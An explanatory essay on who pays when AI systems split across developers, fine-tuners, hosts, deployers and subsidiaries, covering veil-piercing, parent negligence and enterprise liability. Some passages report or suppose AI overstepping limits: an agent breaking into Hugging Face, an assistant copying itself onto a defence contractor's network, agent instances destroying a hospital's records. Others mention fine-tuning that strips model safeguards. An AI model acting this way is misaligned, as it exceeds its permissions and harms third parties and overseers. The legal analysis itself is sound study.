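# Holding AI developers accountable when systems are split across instances, subsidiaries and deployers

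## Who stands between an AI developer and the person harmed?

Courts use liability law to decide who must compensate the victim of a harm. This law is awkward to apply to artificial intelligence (AI) because one company rarely builds and runs a whole AI system. One firm trains the underlying model, a second adapts it, a third supplies the computers, and the firm the victim knows by name may have written none of the software that went wrong. Any of these firms may also be a group of legally separate companies under one owner. Judges have dealt with divided businesses for generations, but few AI liability cases have reached them so far, according to Tom Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (2026), a law-firm summary of the English position.

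### One request, five roles

A model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or a command. It consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. An agent is a model plus software that carries out the model's commands, for instance by sending emails or editing files.

Suppose a small building firm uses an agent to chase overdue invoices. The firm is the agent operator, which means it sets the agent running, gives it its goal and grants it access to tools and accounts, here a mailbox and the customer ledger. It types one line asking the agent to get these customers to pay. The line goes first to the company that sells the invoice-chasing product. This company is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own activity or offers it to others. Its software adds standing instructions that the building firm never sees, retrieves the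 customers' records and sends everything to an API host, a company that runs a model on its computers and sells access to it over the internet. (An API, or application programming interface, is the connection through which one program calls another.) The host's version of the model came from a fine-tuner, an organisation that trains an existing model further for its own purpose, in this case on bookkeeping letters. The developer is the organisation that trained the underlying model. The host returns a draft and the deployer's software sends it to a customer, who may receive a polite reminder or the fortieth threatening email that day.

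The host had part of the evidence needed to notice the fortieth email. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a host that logs each call to the model with its input, output, time, session and account. The host can suspend the account, but it does not see what the agent does with the output. The customer has the emails but cannot tell which model or account was used to write them. If a deployer stands between the host and the building firm, the account in the host's log belongs to the deployer, so identifying the firm also requires the deployer's records.

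Knowledge of the risks is just as scattered. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know their models' limitations and common failures but not how the models will eventually be used. Deployers know the use but may never hear of the failures. A fine-tuner can change the model's behaviour more deeply than a deployer's instructions can, and can do so without anyone's help. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a firm can fine-tune a model without knowing how the developer built it, and that the developer need not know why or how anyone fine-tunes it.

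How a developer releases a model largely determines what it can see and change afterward. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers acts as its own API host. It can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards or withdraw the model, which are among the controls listed in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer has none of these controls over the downloaded copies. It also cannot trace a particular misuse to its source, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Safeguards built into the weights are a poor substitute. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that downstream users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable them. Researchers have undone even tamper-resistant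 training with fewer than 100 examples, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

Sometimes no single company's part is faulty on its own. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a hypothetical workplace mental-health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A company database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and an open-weight model writes a crisis response. The employee's moment of stress ends in a formal report. Each component did roughly what its maker intended, so an investigator who tested them one at a time might find no fault.

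One company can fill several of the five roles. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents. OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding software for ChatGPT Agent, and can see how people use it. HubSpot's Breeze agents, by contrast, run on OpenAI's models inside HubSpot's software, and a business customer configures them. The Index describes the result as a joint product in which neither HubSpot nor its customer fully controls or sees the other's contribution. Nearly all of the 30 agents use GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so many different chains of companies lead back to the same few developers.

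Lawyers and legislators define these roles differently, which matters once a statute assigns duties by role. In a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter AI liability, a "distributor" can be an API host, a reseller or a firm that fine-tunes models for resale. The bill's definition of "deployer" is broad enough to include the agent operator.

### Three ways to split a system

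In corporate splitting, one business divides itself among several companies. Each company has separate legal personality, meaning that it holds its own property, signs its own contracts and owes its own debts. Limited liability usually goes with this, so a company's owners, including a parent company, can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. A developer could therefore keep its model weights in one subsidiary, its computers in another and its customer contracts in a third, and a victim with a claim against the third could not ordinarily collect from the other two. A bank that lends to a subsidiary with few assets can protect itself by demanding a guarantee from the parent. A person injured by the subsidiary had no such chance to bargain, which is why limited liability attracts more criticism in injury cases than in commercial ones. Courts can address corporate splitting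 through exceptions to this separation, chiefly veil-piercing, which makes a company's owners answer for its debts, and enterprise liability, which holds several companies liable because they act as one business.

Those exceptions do little about contractual splitting, in which independent firms deal with each other through licences and terms of service. If the fine-tuner has no ownership tie to the host, there is no corporate veil between them to pierce. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that such firms divide losses among themselves primarily by contract, and the Future of Life Institute accuses developers of routinely using contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies that can hardly test or fix the model. But a contract between two companies does not normally take away the rights of an injured person who never signed it. A court would have to decide what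 each firm owed to people outside the contract and, if several firms fell short, how to divide the loss among them.

California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, removes one defence. Under the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *AB 316* page reproduces, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still bring evidence that another person or company was at fault, so everyone in the chain can still blame a firm upstream.

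Splitting a system across instances makes harm harder to trace, but it does not add defendants. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and memory, and an operator can start dozens at once. The developer of Kimi K2.5 advertises a swarm of up to 100 sub-agents, according to Arbel, Goldstein and Salib's *How to Count AIs* (2026). Instances own nothing and cannot be sued, and an operator with 40 of them is still one defendant. In their example, a householder's AI assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, and calls on other companies' models, to speed up the home internet connection. Three months later FBI agents arrive because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and no company acknowledges the one that approved the connection. Company law does not solve this problem, so the remedy has to come from records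 and identification. The minimum is what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, a link from an AI's action to the human or company responsible. They argue that thick identity is also needed, meaning a way to distinguish one agent from others as a lasting unit with its own goals.

### The hospital's $30 million

In this hypothetical case, a developer releases an open-weight model. A fine-tuner adapts it for database work, and an API host serves the adapted version. An agent operator, which is also the deployer because it uses the system in its own business, starts 40 instances to clear out old files for its clients. The instances get into the systems of a hospital that is not a client and destroy its records, causing a $30 million loss. The operator has $50,000, the fine-tuner has $2 million, and the developer and the host each have billions. All four companies are independent, and the hospital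 has no contract with any of them.

The hospital will look first for direct liability, meaning liability for a defendant's own wrongful conduct, usually negligence. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which is supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on AI harms. The statement does not bind courts, though English judges have followed the taskforce's earlier work on cryptocurrency, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). On Whittaker's summary, a defendant is negligent if it owed the victim a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused foreseeable harm. An operator that gave 40 instances permission to delete files and then left them unattended is an obvious candidate for such a claim. The hospital would also want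 to know whether the fine-tuner's extra training weakened a safeguard and whether the host ignored signs of trouble.

Vicarious liability is liability for someone else's wrong because of one's relationship to them, such as an employer's liability for an employee. According to the taskforce, the operator cannot be vicariously liable under English law for the 40 instances, as it could be for 40 careless clerks, because an AI system is not a legal person and so cannot commit a wrong. If a human employee of the operator used the agents carelessly, the operator would be vicariously liable for that employee. Otherwise the hospital must show that the operator itself was at fault.

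Strict liability, most familiar from cases about defective products, would spare the hospital that task because it does not require proof of carelessness. According to Enyo Law, however, strict product liability in England currently applies to AI only inside physical goods such as robots, and it covers death, injury and damage to private property. An agent that exists purely as software and wipes an institution's files falls well outside that scope.

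Finally, suppose a court finds all four companies at fault and assigns 50% of the fault to the operator, 30% to the fine-tuner, and 10% each to the host and the developer. Under several liability, each company owes only its own share of the loss, so the operator owes $15 million, the fine-tuner $9 million, and the host and the developer $3 million each. The operator can pay only $50,000 and the fine-tuner only $2 million. The other two pay in full, so the hospital recovers $8.05 million and bears the remaining $21.95 million itself.

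Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the whole loss from any liable party. The hospital can demand all $30 million from the host and leave the host to pursue the others. Wang and colleagues describe product liability similarly, saying that everyone in the chain of sale is liable to the injured person and that the court lets them sort out who ultimately pays. Unless the court made the developer absorb part of what the two poorer companies could not pay, the host would recover at most $5.05 million and bear at least $24.95 million of the loss for a tenth of the fault. The host's lawyers could reasonably call this unjust, but somebody must bear the shortfall, and the hospital was not at fault at all.

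But joint and several liability only helps a victim who has established that a solvent company is liable for at least part of the harm. If the court finds only the operator and the fine-tuner at fault, the hospital gets at most $2.05 million under either rule, about 7% of its loss.

### Three tests

A liability rule can be judged by three questions about the party on whom it places the loss.

Even large, technically expert companies can struggle to identify the responsible party. Chocron and colleagues describe how an autonomous agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in one of its own evaluations. The agent was identified as OpenAI's only when the two investigations connected. The hospital has one advantage because the 40 instances ran through an API host, which probably kept logs that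 tie them to an account. If the operator had downloaded the weights and run them on its own machines, there would be no host logs to search.

Could that party have prevented the harm? Reed and colleagues, who write about regulation rather than damages, would allocate responsibility by each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, with the regulated user remaining primarily responsible. The operator could have withheld permission to delete. The fine-tuner could have tested its version on dummy records. The host could have suspended the account if something in the traffic had given it reason to. The developer could have done more testing or declined to release the weights, but by the night of the deletion it had no way to stop the model.

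The operator is judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets or too little insurance to pay what a court awards. Its $50,000 would cover one six-hundredth of the hospital's $30 million loss. Having so little to lose also gives the operator less reason to take care beforehand, because it loses the same $50,000 whether its agents do $1 million of damage or $30 million. The host and the developer could each pay in full, but each has a serious argument that it could not have prevented this loss. The host never saw the hospital's systems, and the developer lost control of the copy when the fine-tuner downloaded it.

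## When do courts make a parent company pay for its subsidiary?

If the operator in the hospital's case still had only $50,000 but was a wholly owned subsidiary of a company worth billions, the hospital would like the parent to pay. The first obstacle is an 1897 decision about a London boot business.

Aron Salomon ran his business under his own name until he sold it to a company he had formed for the purpose. He took almost all the shares, and his wife and five children took one each. The company also owed him £10,000 of the price, secured on its assets, so he would be paid before its suppliers if it failed. It soon failed, and the liquidator, who was collecting money for the unpaid creditors, argued that the company was a sham and that Salomon owed its debts. In *Salomon v Salomon*, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that Salomon did not owe the debts because the company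 was a separate legal person. Lord Herschell asked why a creditor should care whether seven people owned the capital or one person owned nearly all of it.

Courts also give parent companies limited liability, although the usual reasons for it fit them less well. Thompson (1991), in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, explains that limited liability lets people buy shares without investigating how rich the other shareholders are, which makes large stock markets possible. A parent that owns every share of its subsidiary has no fellow shareholders to investigate. Even if the parent had to pay the subsidiary's debts, its own shareholders would lose no more than they had invested. The rule lets the parent risk only a fixed part of the group's money on one venture. Jonathan Landers, whom Thompson cites, concluded from the history that limited liability was never meant to shield parents from their subsidiaries'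 debts.

### The American test

Veil-piercing is the exception to Salomon's rule. American states word the test differently, but a claimant usually has to prove two things. The first is a unity of interest and ownership so close that the company and its owner no longer exist separately, though many courts refer to "control" or "domination" instead. The second is that respecting the separation would sanction a fraud or promote injustice.

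In *Sea-Land Services v. Pepper Source* (1991), the federal appeals court in Chicago said that an unpaid judgment does not count as the injustice needed to pierce the corporate veil, since every claimant who asks for piercing has one. The court required some further wrong, such as a parent causing both the subsidiary's liabilities and its inability to pay them, or a scheme that puts the assets in one company and the liabilities in another.

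To decide whether the two companies were separate, judges consider whether the parent gave the subsidiary enough capital for its business, mixed their money, drained the subsidiary's funds, or ignored formalities such as board meetings and separate records. They also look for shared directors, staff, offices and bank accounts. Thompson started with 85 different reasons when coding what judges wrote. There is no formula for how many factors a claimant needs or how much each weighs, and courts disagree about what some of them show. Macey and Mitts, in *Finding Order in the Morass* (2014), found that some courts treat a failure to pay dividends as a reason to pierce, while others treat paying dividends as a reason.

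Leaving the test vague has some merit. Thompson compares it to insider trading law, where a more exact rule might only help investors and their lawyers plan around it. State laws already limit the dividends a company may pay, for example, but courts still need veil piercing for owners who leave a company with few assets.

*Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) shows that underfunding a company may not be enough to make its owner liable. Walkovszky was hit by a taxi in New York. The company that owned it had two cabs and $10,000 of liability insurance, the legal minimum. Carlton was a shareholder in ten such companies, which, according to the complaint, shared their finances, supplies, repairs, employees and garages. The New York Court of Appeals held that these allegations did not make Carlton personally liable. The law allowed him to divide a fleet among companies and carry the minimum insurance,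 and if the minimum was too low, the legislature could raise it. Walkovszky had to allege that Carlton was really running the business as his own, for instance by moving money in and out of the companies to suit himself. Judge Keating dissented, arguing that owners who deliberately underfund a company in a business that is bound to injure people should be liable for the injuries. Walkovszky then amended his complaint, and the courts let it proceed.

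In *Fletcher v. Atex* (1995), people who had used Atex keyboards at work sued the computer systems maker and its parent, Eastman Kodak, for repetitive strain injuries. As evidence that Kodak controlled Atex, they showed that Kodak swept Atex's cash into a central account, had to approve its major spending, placed Kodak people on its board and let the Kodak logo appear on Atex packaging. A brochure also described the two companies as having merged. The federal appeals court in New York ruled for Kodak without a trial. Cash sweeping is ordinary treasury management if the accounts record what each company owns, and a parent that approves large expenditures is behaving like any majority shareholder. The claimants had no evidence that Kodak had used Atex to commit a fraud or injustice, which they needed to hold Kodak liable.

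The Fletcher court applied the law of Delaware, where Atex was incorporated. It is hard to pierce the corporate veil under Delaware law. Macey and Mitts quote a federal judge there who required "fraud or something like it", and Thompson found eleven decisions under Delaware law, none of which pierced the veil. Eleven cases are too few to prove much, but founders choose where to incorporate, with no say from the strangers their company may injure. Some states have applied their own law to protect residents from out-of-state companies, so the founders' choice does not always determine which law applies.

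### The English version is narrower

Cape Industries was an English company whose subsidiaries mined asbestos in South Africa. Another subsidiary marketed the asbestos in the United States, and workers at a factory in Texas fell ill. Cape settled the first claims and then stopped defending itself in Texas. The remaining workers won a default judgment and asked the English courts to enforce it. Under English law they had to show that Cape had been present in the United States, which was true only if the marketing subsidiary's office counted as Cape's.

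In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), the Court of Appeal refused to ignore the legal separation between a parent company and its subsidiaries merely because doing so seemed just, or because the group operated as one economic unit. The court accepted that Cape, the parent, had probably arranged its American business to keep future asbestos liabilities away from itself, and held that company law entitled it to do so.

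The Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine further in *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), a divorce case. A judge had awarded Yasmin Prest £17.5 million, but companies that her husband controlled owned the houses she hoped to receive. Lord Sumption divided the older cases into concealment and evasion. In a concealment case, someone uses a company to hide the real actor or owner, and the court can identify them without piercing the corporate veil. In an evasion case, someone who already has a legal obligation deliberately uses a company they control to avoid it. In *Jones v Lipman* (1962), for example, a man agreed to sell a house, changed his mind and transferred it to a company he controlled. The court ordered him and the company to complete the sale. In Lord Sumption's view, courts may pierce the veil only in evasion cases, and only to take away the advantage gained.

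Michael Prest had put the houses into the companies long before the marriage broke down, so he had not done it to evade an obligation to his wife. The court awarded her the houses on a different ground. Because he had paid for them, it found that the companies held them on trust for him, and a court can divide a husband's property on divorce. Several of the other judges were unwilling to say that concealment and evasion cover every possible case, so English law may still contain exceptions that nobody has identified.

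Timing is therefore a serious problem for the hospital, because a parent that sets up a poorly funded subsidiary before any agent has run owes the hospital nothing yet and so has no obligation to evade. The hospital's case would be better if the parent had moved the subsidiary's assets out after the files disappeared, though insolvency law has its own remedies for that.

### How often claimants succeed

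Thompson made the first large count of veil-piercing cases, working with a team of law students to code 1,583 American decisions in the Westlaw database through 1985. Courts had pierced the veil in 40.18% of them, but in none of the nine cases against shareholders of public companies. Parent companies fared somewhat better than individual owners, who lost 43.13% of the time.

*The Modern Law of Corporate Groups* (Matheson, 2009) covers only claims against parent companies. Courts pierced the corporate veil in 74 of the 360 cases, or 20.56%. *Veil-Piercing* (Oh, 2010) covers a larger and more varied set of 2,908 cases, the oldest from 1658. For the United Kingdom, *Disregarding the Salomon Principle* (Dignam and Oh, 2018) covers 213 cases between 1885 and 2014. It includes only the last relevant decision in each dispute, and has 216 outcomes because some cases involved different kinds of defendant.

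| Count | Decisions covered | Pierced, all cases | Pierced, corporate owners only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson | US, to 1985 | 40.2% of 1,583 | 36.8% of 386 |
| Oh | US, to 2006 | 48.5% of 2,908 | 41.2% of 889 |
| Matheson | US, parents only | not applicable | 20.6% of 360 |
| Dignam and Oh | UK, 1885–2014 | 35.7% of 216 | 29.7% of 64 |

American estimates of how often courts pierce the veil against corporate owners differ by a factor of two, so no single figure is reliable as the rate. Researchers choose different search terms, periods and definitions of a piercing case. The trend is also uncertain. Thompson found that the rate stayed flat from before 1960 into the 1980s. In 2010, Richmond McPherson and Nader Raja added later cases to his and reported a decline.

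The counts also disagree about injured people. Thompson found that courts pierced in 30.97% of tort cases (claims for civil wrongs such as negligence) and 41.98% of contract cases. One would expect the reverse, because commercial creditors had a chance to bargain beforehand. Part of the reason is that contract creditors could often say an owner had misled them about the company's finances or about who would pay. Judges who accepted this almost always pierced. But courts still pierced more often in contract cases after Thompson removed the cases involving misrepresentation.

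Oh, who put fraud in its own category, found that tort claims succeeded more often than contract claims. Macey and Mitts objected that a fraud case can be classified as either, so the coder's choice, not the data, determines which type of claim appears more successful. Dignam and Oh replied that every study of judicial opinions involves such choices and that nobody has shown that they explain all the differences. Their own British data again showed a higher success rate in tort (29.17%) than in contract (24.36%). Unusually, corporate owners lost more often than individuals in the tort cases. But there were only 24 tort claims in 130 years, of which seven succeeded. If one of those seven had failed, the tort rate would have been 25%, almost the same as the contract rate.

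Who is suing may matter too. Dignam and Oh found that individuals in the British cases who tried to reach a corporate owner succeeded in one case out of ten, while companies and other private entities succeeded in 15 out of 47. Ten cases are too few to prove much, but the hospital would belong to the group that succeeded more often.

The reasons judges give are a poor guide to what will persuade the next judge. In Thompson's statistical model, the labels "alter ego" and "instrumentality" were most strongly associated with piercing, but they do little more than restate the result. Findings of control have the same problem, because the judge who writes them also decides whether to pierce, and a judge who has decided to pierce is unlikely to write that the subsidiary was independent.

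A larger problem is that all these researchers counted written decisions, and most disputes never produce one. An owner who knows the evidence is bad will often settle, and a claimant with a weak case may never name the parent. Thompson points out that if defendants believe thin funding leads to piercing, they will settle those cases before trial, and the remaining ones will make thin funding look less important than it is. So the hospital cannot treat 20% or 40% as its chance of success. Those figures also don't show how often parents pay, because some pay voluntarily to protect a business relationship or a reputation.

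Boyd and Hoffman (2010), in *Disputing Limited Liability*, started with complaints rather than written opinions. They cite earlier work in which only about 3% of federal trial judges' actions came with a written opinion. They took a large sample of federal cases filed between 2000 and 2005 in which a party asked for piercing, and followed the motions in each. Most complaints combined several kinds of claim, which makes the argument about tort and contract seem partly artificial, since a dispute may be labeled "a tort case" only because of which claims remain when a judge writes an opinion. They also found that companies with few employees were more likely to lose piercing motions than companies with many. Their method leaves out disputes that settle before anyone files a complaint, but it includes many that the other counts miss.

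British claimants kept trying to pierce the corporate veil after *Adams*. Dignam and Oh recorded 37 cases from 1985 to 1994, with a success rate of 21.62%, and 63 cases in the next decade, with a success rate of 38.10%. The Court of Appeal, which had decided *Adams*, was the court most willing to pierce over the whole period. However, government bodies pursuing crime or fraud won more than half their cases, and they account for much of the overall British success rate.

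### Is the doctrine incoherent?

In 1926 Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge in New York, complained that the law on parents and subsidiaries was "enveloped in the mists of metaphor". In 1985 Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel compared piercing the corporate veil to lightning, calling it "rare, severe, and unprincipled". Their complaint is easy to understand, because a judge will often list a dozen facts about bank accounts and board meetings, call the subsidiary an "alter ego" and hold the parent liable, even though many subsidiaries with the same facts still shield their parents.

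Others think the outcomes of these cases make more sense than the courts' explanations. Franklin Gevurtz, in *Piercing Piercing* (1997), blamed much of the confusion on the labels courts used and recommended asking what the owner had done to the creditors. The owner might have deceived them, taken the company's assets for personal use, or run a dangerous business with too little money behind it.

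Macey and Mitts argue that judges pierce the corporate veil for one of three purposes, whatever reasons they write in their opinions. The first is to carry out the aim of a statute, such as an environmental or pensions law. The second is to hold an owner responsible for leading a creditor to believe that the owner would pay, where this falls short of legal fraud. The third is to protect the fair division of an insolvent company's assets when the owner has taken them or passed them to a favoured creditor. Macey and Mitts used software to classify 9,380 opinions, and report that these purposes predicted the outcomes better than the courts' stated doctrines did. Thin funding was an especially poor predictor. They found no case in which a court pierced the veil for that reason alone, and they note that legislatures generally let people start companies with almost no capital.

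This is a fair answer to the charge that the outcomes are random. It is less useful for predicting one, because the software analyzed opinions written after the judges had decided, and the hospital's lawyers have to advise before any opinion exists. The theory also works against the hospital, which relied on no promise from the operator's parent. Unless a statute applies or the parent stripped the subsidiary of assets, the hospital can argue only that the subsidiary was thinly funded. Macey and Mitts say that argument never succeeds on its own, and it failed against Carlton.

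### Suing the parent for its own wrong

Dignam and Oh left *Chandler v Cape* (2012) out of their count because the judges in that case ruled out piercing the corporate veil. The claimant still won against the same corporate group that had avoided paying in *Adams*.

David Chandler worked for a Cape subsidiary in Uxbridge between 1959 and 1962. Dust blew across the site from its open-sided asbestos factory. In 2007 he learned that he had asbestosis. The subsidiary no longer existed and its insurance did not cover the disease, so he sued Cape, the parent company, for its own negligence. Cape had employed a medical adviser for the whole group and had directed much of the group's work on asbestos and health. It also knew how the Uxbridge factory operated.

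The Court of Appeal held that Cape had owed Chandler a duty of care directly. Lady Justice Arden described circumstances in which a parent may owe such a duty to its subsidiary's employees:

- the two companies are in the same business in the relevant respect;
- the parent has, or ought to have, better knowledge of health and safety in that industry;
- the parent knew, or ought to have known, that the subsidiary's system of work was unsafe;
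- the parent knew, or ought to have foreseen, that the subsidiary or its employees would rely on it to use its better knowledge to protect them.

For the last of these, a court may look at whether the parent had a practice of intervening in the subsidiary's operations, even on matters other than safety.

The Supreme Court has since extended the idea beyond employees and made it less of a checklist. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), some 1,800 Zambian villagers sued the owner of a copper mine and its English parent company, Vedanta, alleging that the mine had polluted their water and land. Lord Briggs said that no special law of negligence applies to parent companies. Whether a parent owes a duty depends on how far it uses its ownership to take over, supervise or advise on the subsidiary's activities. He gave several examples. A parent might write group-wide safety rules that contain a mistake,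 which each subsidiary then follows. It might train people in its rules, supervise them and enforce compliance. It might also tell the public that it supervises its subsidiaries and then fail to do so, and that failure can itself be the breach.

In *Okpabi v Shell* (2021), more than 40,000 residents of the Niger Delta sued Shell's parent company and the Nigerian subsidiary that operated the pipelines over oil spills. The Court of Appeal had stopped the claim against the parent, partly because it thought Shell had merely issued standard policies to companies all over the world. The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It rejected any general rule that group policies can never create a duty, and it criticised the lower courts for trying to settle how the group worked before the residents had seen its internal documents. *Vedanta* and *Okpabi* established only that the claimants had an arguable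 case. Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting liability, so neither Supreme Court decision establishes what a parent must do to meet its duty.

The leading American case interprets a statute. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the federal government wanted a parent company to help pay for cleaning up a polluted chemical plant in Michigan. The statute imposes the cost on whoever "operated" the facility. The Supreme Court held that a parent that merely controls its subsidiary pays only if a court pierces the veil, but a parent that operates the plant itself is directly liable. For this purpose operating means managing or directing work that has to do with pollution, such as waste disposal or compliance with environmental rules. (Economists have since linked the ruling to more pollution from subsidiaries' plants.)

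The same people often work for both a parent and its subsidiary, so the Court presumed that a director who sits on both boards acts for the subsidiary when making decisions about the subsidiary's plant. But one of the parent's managers, who held no position at the subsidiary, had played a prominent part in the plant's environmental affairs, and the Court sent the case back for a closer look at what he had done.

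Courts can also hold a parent liable under state negligence law, without a pollution statute. In *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007), a refinery fire in Illinois killed two mechanics, and their families blamed a cost-cutting budget that the parent had imposed. The Illinois Supreme Court held that setting budgets is a normal part of ownership, but that a parent can be liable if it directs how the subsidiary carries out the budget strategy, disregards the subsidiary's judgement and interests, and could have foreseen the injury.

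Suppose the parent's head office wrote the rules for the operator's agents. It let them delete files without asking a person first, and it turned down a request for someone to watch the 40 instances at night. To pierce the veil, a lawyer would have to ask for board minutes and bank records, which a well-advised group keeps in order. If the lawyer sued the parent for negligence instead, the questions would be who approved the deletion rule and what they knew about the risk. The answers would help explain why the hospital lost its files, and orderly accounts would be no defence. The claim would also be against the company whose staff could have prevented the loss and which can afford to pay for it.

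The hospital would still have to prove that the parent was careless and that the carelessness caused the loss, whereas a court that pierces the veil makes the parent pay what the subsidiary already owes. The parent will hold most of the evidence. It could also distinguish *Chandler*, *Vedanta* and *Okpabi*, which concerned sick people and contaminated land, by arguing that deleted files are a purely financial loss, which English negligence law compensates much less readily.

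A parent can also reduce its exposure by staying out of its subsidiaries' safety decisions, although it may be the only company in the group that understands the danger. This is a drawback of tying liability to involvement. Lord Briggs's point about public statements limits the problem somewhat, because a parent that tells customers and regulators it oversees safety throughout the group may owe a duty even if it never actually oversaw it.

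## When do courts treat several companies as one business?

Sometimes a sister company of the one that caused the harm holds the money. Suppose one entrepreneur owns three companies. An agents company started the 40 instances and has $50,000. A billing company collects the clients' fees and has $12 million, and a staffing company employs everyone who works for either. Veil-piercing normally makes a company's owners liable for its debts, but the billing company owns no shares in the agents company. To reach the $12 million directly, the hospital would have to persuade a court that the three companies are one business, an argument known as enterprise liability.

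Lawyers use the same name for two other ideas. Theorists of accident law use it for the view that a business should pay for the accidents its activity typically causes, even if its managers were not careless. In cases about dangerous products, it often means that rival makers share liability when the victim cannot tell whose product did the damage. "Industry-wide liability" is a clearer name for that idea.

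*Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968) is a well-known application of the theorists' view. A Coast Guard sailor returned drunk to his ship in a floating dry dock and, for no clear reason, turned the wheels that controlled the dock's valves, flooding the dock and partly sinking the ship. Judge Henry Friendly made the government pay for the damage to the dock, because a business (here, running ships with crews) should answer for accidents characteristic of its activities. The same reasoning underlies much of modern vicarious and product liability. However, it does not treat several companies as one, and it depends on the court already knowing whose business the accident belongs to. Lost files are a typical accident of running deletion agents, but arguably also of hosting them, or of training a model that people use to delete things. In the original case, with four independent companies,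 each could call the risk characteristic of another's business.

*The Rise of Corporate Cross-Entity Liability* lists four ways to make a company pay for harm that another company mainly caused: enterprise liability, veil-piercing, vicarious liability and liability for breach of a duty. They differ a good deal in what the claimant has to prove.

### One business in several companies

Adolf Berle, a law professor at Columbia, gave the one-business argument its classic form in *The Theory of Enterprise Entity* (1947). He reasoned that when a state registers a company, it gives legal form to a business that exists or is about to. Courts can usually presume that the company and the business have the same boundaries. But if someone shows that several companies make up one business, the court can treat them as one, and the assets of all of them are then liable for the business's debts. On this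 reasoning, the claimant has to show that the debtor business extends beyond one company, but does not have to prove fraud.

The theory does not make the human owner liable. The New York judges who ruled for Carlton, the taxi owner, cited Berle and accepted that Walkovszky might collect from all ten cab companies if they were really one business, but not from Carlton. Even with that limit, the theory would raise the money available to the hospital from $50,000 to at least $12.05 million, about 40% of its loss.

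The billing company's own creditors might object, because a bank that studied the company's accounts before lending to it would have to compete with a $30 million claim from a hospital it had never heard of. Richard Posner, then a law professor, made this point in 1976 against Jonathan Landers, who wanted courts to pool the assets of affiliated companies more readily. Posner argued that if lenders cannot rely on the separation between companies, they have to investigate the whole group, and borrowers pay for the investigation. The objection is weaker where the bank has already taken guarantees from every company in the group, as banks often do.

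Texas courts tried the one-business approach for about twenty years. In *Paramount Petroleum v. Taylor Rental Center* (1986), a Houston appeals court reasoned that companies which combine their resources for a common business purpose may each owe the debts they run up in pursuing it. Judges looked for:

- shared employees, offices and accounting;
- a common business name;
- one company paying another's staff, or using them for its own work;
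- undocumented transfers of money;
- an unclear division of profits and losses.

The entrepreneur's three companies would meet several of these, but so would many honest corporate groups. The Supreme Court of Texas rejected the theory in *SSP Partners v. Gladstrong Investments (USA)* (2008). A five-year-old boy had died in a house fire, and his parents blamed a defective child-resistant mechanism on a disposable lighter. They sued both SSP, which sold the brand in its Circle K shops, and Gladstrong USA, which imported it. Each settled for $1.6 million. SSP wanted Gladstrong USA to reimburse it, but the Texas statute it relied on puts that duty only on manufacturers, and Gladstrong USA had never manufactured lighters.

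SSP therefore pointed to the importer's parent in Hong Kong. The parent had designed the safety wheel and told the Chinese factory how to build the lighters. It shared the importer's profits, paid for the product recall and described the importer as its "branch office". All but one of the two companies' employees belonged to the same family. SSP argued that if the two companies were one business, the importer should carry a manufacturer's duties.

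The court held that companies do not owe each other's obligations merely because they are parts of a single business. It regarded setting up affiliates to limit liability as lawful and commonplace, even when the affiliates pursue a common goal. A claimant also needs evidence of abuse, such as fraud, evading an existing obligation or getting around a statute. Whitaker Chalk (2009), a law firm, illustrated the change with two companies that share offices, employees, officers and even an accounting department. In Texas, a client can no longer make the related company pay on those facts alone.

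In *Pertuis v. Front Roe Restaurants, Inc.* (2018), South Carolina's Supreme Court adopted the Texas reasoning in a minority shareholder's dispute over three restaurant companies that the trial court had treated as one business. According to Patterson, a claimant there must now prove not only that the companies' operations were intertwined, but also that blurring the boundaries between them resulted in something like bad faith, fraud or injustice. Courts elsewhere have been more generous to claimants. In *Green v. Champion Insurance* (1991), a Louisiana appeals court treated an insolvent insurer and its affiliates as one business, using a list of eighteen factors, none of them decisive on its own.

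Ricks (2025), in *The Political Commitment of the Supreme Court of Texas*, accuses the Texas judges of protecting controlling owners for political reasons and says their reasoning goes beyond the law and sometimes conflicts with it. The judges' concern about honest groups was still reasonable, since few groups could keep limited liability between their members if a shared payroll were enough to lose it. But the abuse requirement is hard on accident victims. A claim against a sister company must again meet roughly the same standard as a veil-piercing claim, and a hospital that cannot show fraud or a suspicious transfer would probably lose to a group with orderly accounts.

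### A British group that asked to be one

Countries differ in how firmly they separate companies in the same group. *Towards a Legal Theory of the Firm* contrasts Germany, which tends to treat a subsidiary as an integral part of the group that controls it, with Britain, which tends to keep them more separate. Yet the English Court of Appeal once came close to Berle's position, in a case where the group itself wanted to be treated as one business.

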